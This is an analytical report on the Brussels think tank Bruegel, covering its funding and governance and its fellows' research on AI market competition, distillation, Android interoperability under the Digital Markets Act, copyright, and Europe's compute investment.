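# Bruegel's research on AI, competition and European digital policy

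## What Bruegel is, who pays for it and how its influence is measured

Bruegel is an economics think tank in Brussels. Its researchers publish studies and policy proposals, some of them on artificial intelligence (AI), mainly for people who make or follow European Union (EU) policy. Two French economists, Jean Pisani-Ferry and Nicolas Véron, founded it in 2005. According to *Think tanks in Brussels* (Blum, 2026), a survey of the sector for the French government's planning office, Bruegel strengthened its reputation during the euro crisis with work on macroeconomic governance. AI belongs to microeconomics, one of Bruegel's five research areas. The others are macroeconomics and EU governance, trade, finance, and energy and climate.

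Bruegel is legally a non-profit association whose members are governments, companies and institutions such as central banks. The members elect a board of eleven. Under Bruegel's *Bylaws* (2026), the member states pick three candidates and the corporate members pick three. Those six choose five more, who cannot be civil servants in the member states' central administrations or employees of corporate members. The board adopts the research programme and the budget and appoints the director. Bruegel's *Board and Scientific Council* page lists Erkki Liikanen, a former European Commissioner, as chair of the 2026–2028 board. The board also includes executives of the investment company Temasek and of a division of S&P Global, both corporate members, but all board members serve in a personal capacity and Bruegel does not pay them.

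Jeromin Zettelmeyer, a macroeconomist who has written mostly on sovereign debt, financial crises and growth, has been director since September 2022. He or a delegate clears every publication, but the bylaws require the content to reflect its authors' views, and Bruegel takes no position of its own. A call to change the EU's AI rules is therefore the view of the fellow who makes it, not of Bruegel, and other fellows may disagree.

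### The researchers and what they publish

Five senior fellows have written much of Bruegel's work on AI. Bertin Martens studies the economics of data and digital regulation. Fiona Scott Morton, a competition economist at Yale, has written on competition between AI assistants. Mario Mariniello covers digital policy and AI rules, Alicia García-Herrero covers China, and Reinhilde Veugelers, a professor at the University of Leuven, works on science and innovation. Christophe Carugati and J. Scott Marcus previously wrote for Bruegel on digital markets and regulation.

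The group is small for its subject. Introducing the 2024–25 research programme, Zettelmeyer (2024) conceded that "The Economic Impact of AI" deserved a successor among the priority topics but did not get one because Bruegel lacked the capacity; Bruegel had explored the question only through AI's effect on labour markets. Two lower-priority projects on AI went ahead. According to Bruegel's *Microeconomic policies* page, the 2025–26 programme gives digital policy more room, focusing on how Europe can combine productivity and autonomy.

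The fellows' publications vary a good deal in depth. Bruegel's membership brochure lists 21 working papers, 33 policy briefs, 44 analyses and 54 First Glance pieces for 2024. A working paper is detailed research that sets out its data or model so that other economists can check it. A policy brief is also long, but it argues for a recommendation and relies more on existing evidence. An analysis is a short article on a single question, and a First Glance is a quick comment on something in the news. Bruegel launched these two short formats in 2023 to reach non-experts. In November 2025, for example, Mariniello wrote a First Glance on the Commission's plan to simplify EU digital law, the "digital omnibus", and in December Martens wrote an analysis of it. These short pieces are useful as a record of expert judgement, but they seldom contain evidence that a reader could test.

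Bruegel's events and podcast mostly add discussion rather than findings. Bruegel held 79 events in 2024, 35 of them behind closed doors, and members get priority access. Its podcast, The Sound of Economics, features conversations between fellows and guests. In the 53-minute review of 2025, a host spoke with Zettelmeyer, Veugelers and a colleague. Another episode covered AI, contracting and the relationship between companies and workers.

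### Basic terms

A few technical terms recur throughout this work. A *foundation model* is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that many applications can build on. Training and running such models takes *compute*, or processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres. Compute is part of the *AI stack*, the layers an AI service depends on: energy, chips, cloud, data, models and applications. *Distillation* means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can let a follower catch up at lower cost. *Tipping* is the point after which a market moves towards a single dominant firm.

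The other terms come from EU law. The *AI Act* of 2024 regulates AI systems by level of risk, with separate rules for general-purpose models. The *Digital Markets Act* (DMA) of 2022 imposes obligations on the largest digital platforms before any abuse occurs, whereas ordinary competition law deals with abuses afterwards. A *gatekeeper* is a platform company that the European Commission has designated under the DMA because other firms depend on it to reach users. Gatekeepers have duties of *interoperability*, which means they must let rival services use the same device or system functions as their own services. For example, another company's voice assistant could work as well on a phone as the manufacturer's.

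### Who pays

Five of the gatekeepers (Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft) help fund Bruegel as *corporate members*, which pay a flat annual subscription. The brochure lists 48 corporate members as of May 2025, most of them banks, investors and energy companies. Eight are technology companies: those five gatekeepers plus Huawei, MediaTek and Nvidia. The list includes no company whose main business is selling AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral.

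Bruegel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) contains the financial statements for that year, and the brochure breaks down the income. Companies supplied 30.3% through subscriptions, states 30.9% and institutional members 8.6%. The remaining 30.2% was other revenue, including EU research grants and projects with private foundations.

The rules on Bruegel's *Transparency* page aim to keep any one payer's share small. Every corporate member pays €50,000 a year, the money goes to core funding rather than a chosen project, and no member may supply more than 5% of the yearly budget. Blum puts that budget at €7.8 million, so a single company's fee is about 0.6% of it, well below the cap. The cap does not apply to a whole industry, and the eight technology companies together pay €400,000, roughly the most that one member could contribute under the rules. Blum still ranks Bruegel first among Brussels think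 tanks for diversity of funding, with 60 funders of five types.

Scholars and managers must also declare their outside interests every year, and Bruegel publishes the declarations on their profile pages. Veugelers (2025), in her *Annual Disclosure of Outside Interests* for 2024, listed her Leuven professorship and an unpaid seat on the Flemish government's science advisory board. These declarations can reveal that a fellow consults for a company, but they don't address the broader worry that the whole institute might be less critical of firms that subscribe to it.

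Bruegel's member governments want it to raise private money. Under their membership agreement for 2026–2028, which is politically but not legally binding, the states should provide at most 45% of revenue and private sources should provide "comfortably above one-third". The agreement sets no upper limit on the private share.

### The 2025 review

Every three years the members, who fund Bruegel, appoint an outside committee to evaluate it, so the committee is independent of the staff but not of the funders. The latest one worked from May to October 2025 under Gertrude Tumpel-Gugerell, a former member of the European Central Bank's executive board, and Jean-Pierre Landau, a former deputy governor of the Banque de France. According to Bruegel's *Review Task Force Report 2025* (2025), the committee interviewed members, staff, researchers and other think tanks, read Bruegel's self-assessment and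 a report by its academic advisers, visited the offices for two days and ran an online survey.

The Task Force reviewed Bruegel favourably and singled out its research on digital regulation and the economics of AI as "of particularly high quality", without discussing any individual paper. Revenue grew by about 23% between 2022 and 2024, which the Task Force attributed mainly to higher private-sector contributions. Corporate subscriptions can explain only part of that growth. LobbyFacts' *Bruegel* entry, which reproduces EU register data, shows €1.98 million from corporate members in 2022. Applying the brochure's percentage to Blum's budget figure gives roughly €2.4 million for 2024. Income from grants and projects grew by more, so the Task Force was probably counting foundation money as well. The companies' share of income barely changed, while the states' share fell from well over a third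 to 31%.

The Task Force advised Bruegel to avoid "excessive reliance on a limited number of private contributors" and to enforce strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. It found that Bruegel's research had stayed independent and called for continued vigilance on this point.

However, the same report's seventh recommendation is that research could leave more room, "in its hypotheses and validation methods", for stakeholders, some of whom are major players in their sectors. Some interviewees also wanted Bruegel to keep competition as a strategic topic and to rely more on members active in that area. For digital markets, those members include the gatekeepers.

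There is a decent case for listening to companies, because they hold data on prices, costs and usage that outside economists cannot see, and a fellow who never talks to them will get things wrong. But members already have a say in the choice of topics. The brochure describes that choice as a joint effort of fellows and members, while research and publication "remain entirely independent". The recommendation would extend members' influence into the research itself, including what a study assumes and how it tests its results. The Task Force does not explain how this fits with its warning about private funders, and the two are hard to reconcile without a rule on disclosing who contributed what.

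The survey gives a rough idea of how outsiders see Bruegel. It drew 164 responses from Bruegel's own contacts, and the Task Force acknowledges that the sample does not represent the wider audience. In one question, respondents judged whether the research is neutral, pro-business or business-critical.

| Respondents | Number | Neutral | Pro-business | Business-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 164 | 68% | 27% | 5% |
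| Academics | 49 | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| Policymakers | 22 | 63% | 32% | 5% |
| Corporate members | 13 | 46% | 46% | 8% |

Corporate members were more than twice as likely as academics to call the research pro-business. One might have expected the opposite, since the companies help fund Bruegel. But only 13 companies answered, so the 46% figure represents six respondents, and one changed answer would shift it by about eight points. Companies may also mean "pro-business" as praise. The question covered all of Bruegel's research, so the answers don't show how respondents viewed its work on AI or digital markets specifically.

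### Criticism of company funding

The most direct published criticism comes from two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Their report *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021) traces links between the ten biggest digital-industry lobbyists in Brussels and the think tanks they support. Bruegel was among the four policy groups with the most links. The count covers declared links, not sums of money.

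Bank and colleagues called Bruegel's analysis of the proposed DMA relatively moderate and noted that it asked for more ambitious competition policy, including stricter merger control. They contrasted it with a Google-sponsored study by another think tank, the European Centre for International Political Economy, which put the cost of the still unpublished EU proposals at about €85 billion. They objected to Bruegel's funding, arguing that a think tank should not rely on digital-industry money while covering the laws that govern the industry, because the resulting conflicts of interest are subtle and affect its coverage over the medium term. They offered no evidence of such an effect at Bruegel, and the one example they examined is evidence against it.

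Blum makes a similar argument about the whole sector. He sees no strict causal link between funding and findings, but thinks money can influence which questions researchers study. He estimates that Google is the largest private donor to Brussels think tanks, giving around €1 million a year. Bruegel's flat fee would be about a twentieth of that.

On its transparency page, Bruegel replies in general terms that a diversified funding base, with public and private subscriptions in balance, helps to protect its independence. Its accounts show what every contributor paid. This answers the charge that a single company could buy a result, but not the structural objection that many small contributors from one industry can share an interest in lighter rules. Campaigners, the press and members of the European Parliament appear to have published no criticism specifically about the funding of Bruegel's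 AI research. Conservative members of the Parliament set up an inquiry into grants to think tanks and other civil society groups, but it concerned the Commission's money, not companies' subscriptions.

### Evidence of influence

Bruegel's media mentions rose from 5,000 in 2019 to 22,477 in 2024. Only about 15% of the mentions appeared in outlets that Bruegel regards as priorities. A mention shows that a journalist found a Bruegel fellow or chart worth citing, but not that an official read the study behind it, let alone that the study changed a law.

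The Task Force also cautions that a change in how views and visitors are counted explains part of the growth in page views, from 4.1 million in 2022 to 11.6 million in 2024. The report's summary gives the same 11.6 million as "website visits", which is a different measure. The Task Force concludes that reaching policymakers is much harder to quantify and asks Bruegel to develop an indicator in time for the next review in 2028.

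In the survey, 78% of policymakers and 92% of corporate members said that Bruegel's proposals have influenced or can influence policymakers at EU level. Because the wording included "can influence", respondents could agree without believing that Bruegel had already influenced anyone. The question about where Bruegel had contributed most to policy debate listed China, trade and EU–UK relations among the areas but not digital policy, so the survey doesn't show how respondents viewed its contribution on AI.

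Meetings are a somewhat more concrete indicator of influence. LobbyFacts lists 34 between Bruegel and commissioners, their cabinets or directors-general, the latest in March 2024. One was a working dinner that Bruegel and more than a dozen other think tanks had with the Commission President's chief of staff before her 2023 State of the Union speech. The listed subjects include banking union, trade and the Green Deal. AI and digital regulation do not appear among them, but the list excludes meetings with the lower-ranking officials who do most of the drafting.

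## Economic arguments about competition and data in AI markets

Most of Bruegel's papers on AI competition base their arguments on market structure: who controls the inputs to an AI service, what a newcomer must spend to enter, and whether a firm that dominates one market can use that position to win another. Mariniello's *Digital Economic Policy* (2022) is the textbook statement of this approach for EU digital markets. The approach needs little data, which helps in a market only a few years old, but its predictions depend on assumptions about technology that has changed quickly.

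### The cost of entry

Seven months after the release of ChatGPT, *Competition in generative artificial intelligence foundation models* (Carugati, 2023) examined three inputs: existing language models, data and compute. Carugati found all three competitive, even though some markets were highly concentrated. Nvidia had 82% of the market for discrete graphics processors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 65% of the cloud market. He considered the entry barriers low or surmountable because a developer could rent compute, use open data sets and adapt someone else's model.

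Carugati's main example was Koala, a chatbot that researchers made by further training Meta's LLaMA model on dialogues. The training took six hours and cost less than $100. Koala performed about as well as closed models trained on far more data. But the example only shows that adapting a model is cheap. Meta had paid for the original training, and Carugati's table lists LLaMA as available only for non-commercial use. Some of the dialogues came from ChatGPT, so Koala also drew on OpenAI's investment.

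Carugati expected competition problems to come later, mainly from *leveraging*, where a firm uses its dominance in one market to promote a product in another. For example, the owner of an operating system might preinstall its own AI application. He doubted that ordinary competition law would often force a company to share its foundation model, since a rival must show, among other things, that the model is indispensable, and developers can usually pick another one.

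A year later, Martens was much less confident about market entry in *Why artificial intelligence is creating fundamental challenges for competition policy* (2024). Training is a fixed cost that developers pay before they serve any customers. Models kept improving as compute grew, and Martens saw no sign of diminishing returns, so developers that wanted to stay at the technological frontier had to keep spending more.

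Martens's figures imply an annual growth rate, though he doesn't state one. Meta was planning a system with 350,000 Nvidia processors at about $30,000 each, or roughly $10 billion, and Martens expected the trend to lead to a trillion-dollar system within a few years. If that took five years, costs would have to grow a hundredfold, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If costs only doubled each year, the system would cost $320 billion after five years. These sums are for a computing facility that can train many models, not for one training run, but either rate supports Martens's point that few companies could pay and no European government could offer a public alternative.

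He found further barriers in the other layers of the AI stack:

- **Chips and cloud.** Only one party can use a processor at a time, and Martens could find no fair way to ration them. Under first-come, first-served, one buyer could take the whole supply and resell it. Quotas would need someone to decide who deserves how much.
- **Data.** Developers had nearly exhausted the supply of high-quality text, and copyright fees would shrink it further.
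- **Models.** About two thirds of foundation models were open, but the best ones were mostly closed.
- **Applications.** A start-up without its own customers needed a large technology company's products, such as office software or a search engine, to reach users.

Start-ups therefore signed what Martens calls "co-opetition" agreements. The start-up gets compute and access to users, and the large company gets the start-up's latest model, but their models still compete. Competition authorities had investigated several of these deals without finding clear evidence of abuse. Martens thought the authorities were focusing on the wrong problem, because no rule on contracts would lower the cost of training.

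Martens concluded that, if costs kept growing exponentially, collaboration might have to take priority over competition, eventually even among the largest firms, with agreed rules for sharing compute and data. That is a drastic conclusion to draw from a cost trend, and he didn't explain who would write the rules or what would keep prices down once the main rivals were partners. He allowed that a new generation of models might have a different cost structure.

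### DeepSeek and distillation

The cost structure of AI development changed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that it said had cost a fraction of what its American rivals spent. Martens had written in July 2024 that there was no sign of diminishing returns to larger models. In *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe*, Martens (2025) wrote that those returns had set in by mid-2024, and he considered R1 part of the shift that followed.

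Developers were now putting more effort into *fine-tuning*, a later and cheaper stage of training. They used worked examples, each with a question and the reasoning steps to the right answer. In distillation, a large "teacher" model can write these examples cheaply for a smaller "student". According to Martens, DeepSeek generated 800,000 of them with its own V3 model and others, including Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and probably OpenAI's o1.

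R1's low price tag covered only fine-tuning. Martens cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, head of the rival developer Anthropic, that DeepSeek had cut training costs eightfold but trailed the best models by a factor of two. The net gain would be about fourfold, in line with the usual pace of improvement.

Distillation lowers the cost of entry, but it also weakens the reward for building the teacher. Suppose a developer spends €1 billion on training and serves 10 billion requests. It must earn 10 cents per request above running costs to break even. A rival that distils the model for €10 million and serves as many requests needs only a tenth of a cent. If customers see little difference in quality, competition pushes the price towards the rival's level and the first developer never recovers its investment. (The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is the one Martens describes.)

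This free-riding has limits. Martens cites research showing that a student model learns poorly from a teacher model that is too far ahead of it, so followers still need capable models of their own. Most developers also forbid customers from using their models to build competing products, although they struggle to enforce this. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models.

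Martens would give developers some protection, but less than in the pre-AI world, because AI itself makes innovation cheaper. Developers could look for suspicious patterns of questions or charge more for long extractions. He does not say how much protection would be enough. Answering that would require data on training costs and margins that companies rarely publish.

### How the predictions held up

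In *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, Küsters and Kullas (2026) updated their March 2024 forecasts for the Centre for European Policy (cep), a German think tank. They did not set out to assess Bruegel's papers, but their update covers the same layers and helps to test these arguments.

| Layer | Carugati, June 2023 | Martens, July 2024 | Küsters and Kullas, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
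| Chips and cloud | Concentrated, but developers can rent | Main barrier to entry | Still the main bottleneck |
| Training data | Open data lowers the barrier | Scarce, and copyright makes it scarcer | Concern has risen moderately |
| Foundation models | Competitive | Frontier needs big-tech money or partners | Much more competitive than expected |
| Applications | Leveraging is a future risk | Start-ups need big tech to reach users | Growing risk of lock-in |

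Martens was right about compute. By mid-2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google still had 63% of the cloud market, almost the same share as in Carugati's figures, and Nvidia had between 80% and 92% of the AI chip market, depending on the segment. But this concentration did not shut competitors out of the market for models. Küsters and Kullas describe real competition among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and on some benchmarks the gap between open and closed models shrank from 8% to 1.7% in a year.

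Carugati's forecast for models therefore looks more accurate, though OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier with the kind of partnerships Martens described. Developers can compete strongly on models while depending on a few suppliers of compute.

Cheaper entry also hasn't guaranteed customers. Küsters and Kullas cite a study of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Closed models accounted for 80% of usage there, although they cost six times as much as open ones on average and performed only modestly better. OpenRouter covers only about 1% of the market, so its users may be unusual. Still, the result suggests that habit, brand and distribution matter as well as quality. Bruegel's most detailed paper on AI competition is about distribution.

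### Android and the Digital Markets Act

Most people carry one phone, so an AI assistant that works badly on it is unlikely to attract them as users. Scott Morton (2026) argues in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* that Google could use its control of Android to tip the market towards its assistant, Gemini. More users would give Google more interactions with which to improve Gemini, which would then attract more users.

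As a remedy, Scott Morton proposes the DMA's interoperability duty, Article 6(7), which gatekeepers must fulfil free of charge. In April 2026 the Commission published draft measures applying this duty to AI services on Android, and she goes through the four groups of functions they cover. For example, a user might want an assistant to answer a friend's text asking when their flight lands.

*Invocation* is how a user calls the assistant. A long press on the home button opens Google's own tools and gives them access to what is on the screen. "Hey Google" works at any time because a dedicated chip detects it, and Google doesn't let other companies use that chip. The draft would let several assistants listen at once, each for its own wake word.

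*Context* is what the assistant can look up, in this case the flight number in your email. Android stores app data in a central index called AppSearch, which only one assistant, the default, can use. A rival would need equal access, including to data that Google's own apps share with Gemini.

*Actions* are what the assistant can do in other apps, such as writing and sending a reply. Google lets only Gemini use the tools for this, including one that operates an app's screen for the user.

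On-device resources let the assistant work quickly without sending everything to the cloud. Scott Morton writes that Google keeps AICore, the system service that runs its small Gemini Nano model, for its own services. The European Commission describes the restriction as narrower. It says on its *Alphabet specification proceedings* page that outside developers can already use these models and that the new measures guarantee them equal performance.

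A user can still install a rival assistant as an ordinary app. Scott Morton accepts this but thinks such an app is unlikely to succeed without the most useful functions.

#### The parallel with search

Scott Morton calls Google's conduct a repeat of its strategy in search. In 2024 a US court found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly through exclusive distribution contracts. Google paid Apple about 36% of search revenue for default placement and required Android phone makers to preinstall Google Search. Rivals received too few queries to improve their products. On Android, Google can now withhold functions as well as buy default placement, which is a more direct method.

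The comparison with search is persuasive on distribution but weaker on learning from users. A search engine needs many users to type an unusual query before it learns which results are good. Carugati had pointed out that a language model can often handle an unusual request from the instructions alone, which would make user data less decisive. Scott Morton also concedes that AI services may face stronger competition today than search did when Google first signed its contracts. She gives no measurement of how much user interactions improve an assistant, so the risk of rapid tipping is plausible but unproven. She argues that authorities should act early because they spent more than a decade on Google's search monopoly with little success.

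Martens's work on DeepSeek suggests another drawback of forced interoperability that Scott Morton doesn't address. If price competition leaves no margin on AI models, large developers can finance them by bundling them with products they already sell. Forced interoperability reduces the profit from bundling, and if investment in large models falls as a result, smaller developers who distil them could suffer too.

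#### The gap on Apple's phones

The draft covers only Android. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Gemini would form the basis of Apple's next models, and Scott Morton fears that this could close the other main route to users. Apple will reportedly pay Google about $1 billion a year. She warns against reading much into that figure, because Google pays Apple more than $20 billion a year for search and could adjust one payment to offset the other.

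Scott Morton argues that Apple cannot escape Article 6(7) by using another company's model. If Siri can use certain iPhone functions when running on Gemini, competing models must be able to use them too. Apple has so far withheld the new Siri from the EU. Scott Morton also wants a separate investigation of Apple's partnership with Google. That seems reasonable given how little of the contract is public, though for the same reason she cannot show that the partnership excludes anyone.

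#### The Commission's decision

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission made the Android measures binding. About 60% of EU users have an Android device, according to its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The procedure clarifies what Google must do and cannot lead to a fine by itself.

The decision keeps the four groups but gives Google more time. The draft had set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for most of the invocation and context features. Google now has until 1 August 2027 for these, and until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once. Scott Morton considered this important because it would stop Google from controlling a single default.

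The Commission's decision came two weeks after Scott Morton's paper, but the timing does not show that the paper influenced it. The Commission had published its draft more than two months before the paper appeared, and the final version is more lenient than the draft she praised. She had been writing about interoperability on Android since 2023, and that earlier work may have played some part, but the Commission does not cite it in its public explanations.

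#### The security objection

An assistant that can read messages and operate a banking app could do serious damage if it is careless or malicious. Apple often argues that opening its system would harm privacy and security. Scott Morton replies that users are asking for an assistant that reads their email, that Apple has already let Google offer AI services to iPhone users, and that a gatekeeper can set standards for companies requesting access. She thinks this "effectively demolishes the privacy argument".

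That claim is too strong. A user's consent doesn't show that an assistant is safe, and Apple's choice of one partner doesn't mean every developer deserves the same trust. Standards are the best part of her answer, but someone has to set and apply them.

The Commission gave the objection more weight. Google may require rivals to meet privacy, security and integrity conditions for five sensitive features, including screen automation and access to stored app data. Google and independent bodies will certify applicants, and must complete each assessment within four weeks. Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this arrangement because Google defines the criteria and approves the certifiers. Some conditions are also vague, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". The five features are among the most valuable to competitors, so a slow or biased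 process could undo much of what the decision grants.

The commentary also notes that the Commission told Apple in 2025 that a gatekeeper could not decide which companies benefit from interoperability. Assistants that act inside other apps probably justify stricter checks than headphones or watches. Still, an outside body that Google did not appoint would be a safer judge of Google's rivals.

#### Will the rule draw AI firms to Europe?

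Scott Morton expects that guaranteed access to European phones would raise the return on founding an AI company in Europe. She cites the 2024 Draghi report on European competitiveness, which found that EU companies receive 6% of global funding for AI start-ups, while American companies receive 61%.

However, access depends on where the users are, not where the developer is. A company in San Francisco gains the same rights on a phone in Lisbon as a company in Paris, and Scott Morton herself counts non-European providers among the beneficiaries. The rule therefore makes serving Europeans more attractive but gives developers little reason to move to Europe. A European start-up may benefit more if its home market is its natural starting point, but it will also face better-funded American assistants with equal access.

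The American funding share is also a problem for her argument, because investors put most of their money into US companies even though, on her account, Google is free to restrict rivals there. Draghi attributed Europe's weakness largely to poor commercialisation of research and an incomplete single market, and access to Android solves only a small part of those problems. Her forecast is best treated as a hypothesis that can be checked after August 2027 by comparing investment in European assistant developers with investment elsewhere.

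#### Declared interests

The paper contains no declaration of interests. Bruegel's *Fiona M. Scott Morton* profile page links to her disclosure, but a reader of the paper alone cannot tell whether she has advised Google, Apple or their competitors. In July 2023, members of the European Parliament objected to her appointment as the Commission's chief competition economist, citing her nationality and her past consulting for technology companies, as Agence Europe reported in *Margrethe Vestager addresses MEPs’ concerns about integrity and nationality*. She withdrew soon afterwards. Her paper argues against the commercial interests of Google and Apple, both of which subscribe to Bruegel, but it would be better if it included a short statement of her interests.

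### Copyright and data

Martens bases his argument about copyright on the fact that a data set, unlike a processor, can serve many users at once. EU law allows developers to train AI on protected works unless the rights holder opts out, and the AI Act requires them to respect the opt-out. In his 2024 competition brief, Martens proposed abolishing the opt-out for AI training. He argued that licensing fees raise costs and reduce the supply of data, and that start-ups suffer most because they cannot afford the deals that large companies sign.

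Later evidence supports his argument about cost. Küsters and Kullas report that Amazon pays the New York Times $20–25 million a year, and that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors, about $3,000 per work. Large developers can absorb such sums more easily than small ones.

Martens is less convincing when he says that abolishing the opt-out would not affect rights holders' traditional income. Carugati had warned that AI answers could keep readers away from the original websites and cost publishers advertising revenue. If publishers then produce less, developers also lose a source of fresh data. Martens accepts that AI developers need some protection from distillation to keep investing, but he gives less weight to the similar argument for authors.

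His reform might also achieve less than he hoped. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised. The court held that the exception for text and data mining does not cover such copies. If higher courts agree, removing the opt-out would not make these copies legal.

Bruegel's work on other data laws follows the same economic logic. Carugati discussed the EU's Data Act, then still a proposal, as a way to help customers switch cloud providers, but doubted that it would increase switching among customers satisfied with their current provider. In a January 2025 policy brief, Martens called for a more coherent set of EU data laws that make it easier to reuse and combine data. He warned that exclusive control rights and high transaction costs can prevent the gains from doing so.

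In *Europeans should be allowed to trade personal data*, Heidhues, Jacobson, Scott Morton and a colleague (2026) propose regulated markets in which users are paid for sharing their data. They reject both unrestricted use by platforms and consent rules so strict that sharing becomes almost impossible. They argue that gatekeepers now capture nearly all the value of personal data, while users lose control of information such as their location and social contacts.

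Payment would give users a share of that value, and other companies might be able to buy data that only gatekeepers now hold. But a user who sells a list of social contacts also reveals information about people who never agreed to the sale. The proposal also conflicts somewhat with Martens's approach, because users can sell only what they have the right to withhold, and every sale adds a transaction cost.

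## Data on Europe's position in compute, chips, finance and jobs

The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. Such shares depend on whether data centres are counted by location or by owner, since one in Frankfurt can belong to an American company. Europe's share is small on any count, and Bruegel's fellows have disagreed about how much that matters. They mostly rely on other people's data, such as chip sales, press reports and company surveys.

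### The 2024 case against catching up

In *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (October 2024), Martens argued that the EU could not afford to match the largest American computing centres and would gain more from building specialised applications on existing models. The Commission was then planning to upgrade EuroHPC, a network of nine public supercomputers, so that start-ups could train AI models on it. These machines were designed for scientific research and had no more than a few thousand of the Nvidia processors that AI training needs.

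Martens based his main estimate on a press report that Meta's most advanced centre held 600,000 AI chips. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $18 billion, more than twice EuroHPC's €7 billion budget for 2021–2027. He assumed that a new generation makes such chips obsolete in less than a year. He then multiplied the $18 billion by nine, one centre for each supercomputer, to get $162 billion a year.

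That total depends heavily on how many centres the EU builds and how long the chips last. The EU could have a competitive centre without building nine copies of Meta's, and older chips can still do useful work. If the chips lasted four years, a single centre would cost $4.5 billion a year. This is over four times EuroHPC's average annual budget, so EuroHPC could not compete with Meta, but EU governments could pay for one centre if they wanted to. The chip count is also uncertain, since Martens had put Meta's planned system at 350,000 processors three months earlier.

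A second calculation estimates how large an economy must be to pay for frontier AI:

1. Digital firms, which make up 10% of GDP, invest €1 trillion in AI.
2. AI raises productivity in the other 90% of the economy by 3%, so GDP grows by 2.7%.
3. The digital firms capture half of the gain, or 1.35% of GDP.
4. To recover €1 trillion, they need a GDP of about €74 trillion (Martens gives 72).

Martens concluded that only the EU, the US and the other advanced economies together form a large enough market. But he counted only one year of benefits. If the gain from each year's investment lasted five years, a GDP of €15 trillion would be enough, which is less than the EU's own. The 3% gain and the half share are also assumptions.

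His earlier point that start-ups need big tech's products to reach users is stronger because it doesn't depend on these numbers. A European developer with a subsidised supercomputer would probably still need an American partner to earn back its training costs. The EuroHPC rules left open how much companies would pay for computing time and whether a start-up could keep running its model on the public machines after training it.

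Martens made the same objection to the Draghi report, which proposed €100 billion for AI infrastructure. Draghi's own data showed that telecoms services had become tiny compared with digital services, yet his recommendations concentrated on telecoms, cloud and AI hardware. Bruegel's newsletter *How should the EU position itself in the AI technology race?* (2024) called this focus "especially misguided in AI". The criticism goes a little too far, since by Martens's own summary Draghi also wanted shared data pools, AI models for particular industries and deeper private equity markets.

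### Did Martens change his view?

In spring 2026 Martens and García-Herrero published *Europe needs a strategy to close the artificial intelligence compute gap*, which argued that Europe could learn from China and from Airbus, the aircraft maker that several European governments built together. Both appeared in July on a Bruegel podcast, *The battle for the AI stack* (2026), which discussed an "Airbus for AI" that would pool compute, capital and expertise across member states.

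Martens clearly changed his recommendation. In 2024 he thought it a mistake to "play the US at its own game", but by 2026 he was co-writing a case for industrial policy. However, his first paper already made an exception in case the European and American markets split. The EU would then want some large-scale infrastructure of its own, he wrote, and would have to subsidise most of it as "the price for geopolitical independence".

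So the most likely explanation is that he came to see a split as more probable. American policy gave him reasons to. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) lists several US steps, including a bill on remote access to American technology that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. The most dramatic step, a June order cutting off foreign users of two Anthropic models, came too late to have prompted the spring paper. His co-author García-Herrero, who is also chief economist for Asia Pacific at the French investment bank Natixis, may have influenced him too. García-Herrero had already written about the Chinese example in *What Can Europe Learn From China's Critical-Tech Innovation Push?* (García-Herrero and Krystyanczuk, 2025).

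The Airbus comparison doesn't answer Martens's earlier objections. He had expected AI chips to be out of date within a year, whereas an airliner design sells for decades. Airbus also sold a finished product to airlines, while pooled compute still needs developers who can find customers. CERRE's *Airbus of… Lessons for European Industrial Collaboration* (2026) observes that calls for an "Airbus of" something recur in European policy debates.

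*Programmable Sovereignty*, a working paper Bruegel issued in September 2026, makes another, less ambitious proposal for pooling. It recommends that countries other than the US and China share just enough compute to make their dependence reversible, without trying to build the whole AI stack. EuroHPC is one of its three precedents. This fits awkwardly with Martens's account of EuroHPC's limits, though a network can be a good model for sharing machines even if the machines are wrong for AI.

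### Gigafactories and InvestAI

The EU has meanwhile chosen to build computing centres for AI. Its *AI factories* are attached to the supercomputer network, and its planned *gigafactories* are much larger. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced *InvestAI*, the funding drive for the gigafactories, in February 2025. The amounts below come from the think tank CEPS (2025), Kapoor's *Europe's AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure* (2026) and Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* (2026). These amounts overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice.

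| Programme | Amount | Who pays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI factories | €10 billion | EU and host countries | CEPS |
| Gigafactories, as planned in 2025 | €20 billion | One third public, the rest private | CEPS |
| Gigafactories, July 2026 call for up to seven | €30 billion or more | Up to €10 billion public, at least €20 billion private | Kapoor |
| InvestAI | €200 billion | €150 billion in business pledges, €50 billion from the EU side | Open Future |

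Three quarters of the InvestAI headline figure is money pledged by companies and investors, not public money. It is unclear from the pledge how much of that investment would have happened anyway.

The original plan was for five gigafactories, each with the capacity of at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to the think tank interface. At the price Martens used, the chips for one site would cost $3 billion. The five sites would have 500,000 chips in total, fewer than he had attributed to Meta alone in 2024. The gigafactories would greatly enlarge Europe's public compute but still leave it behind the largest American companies.

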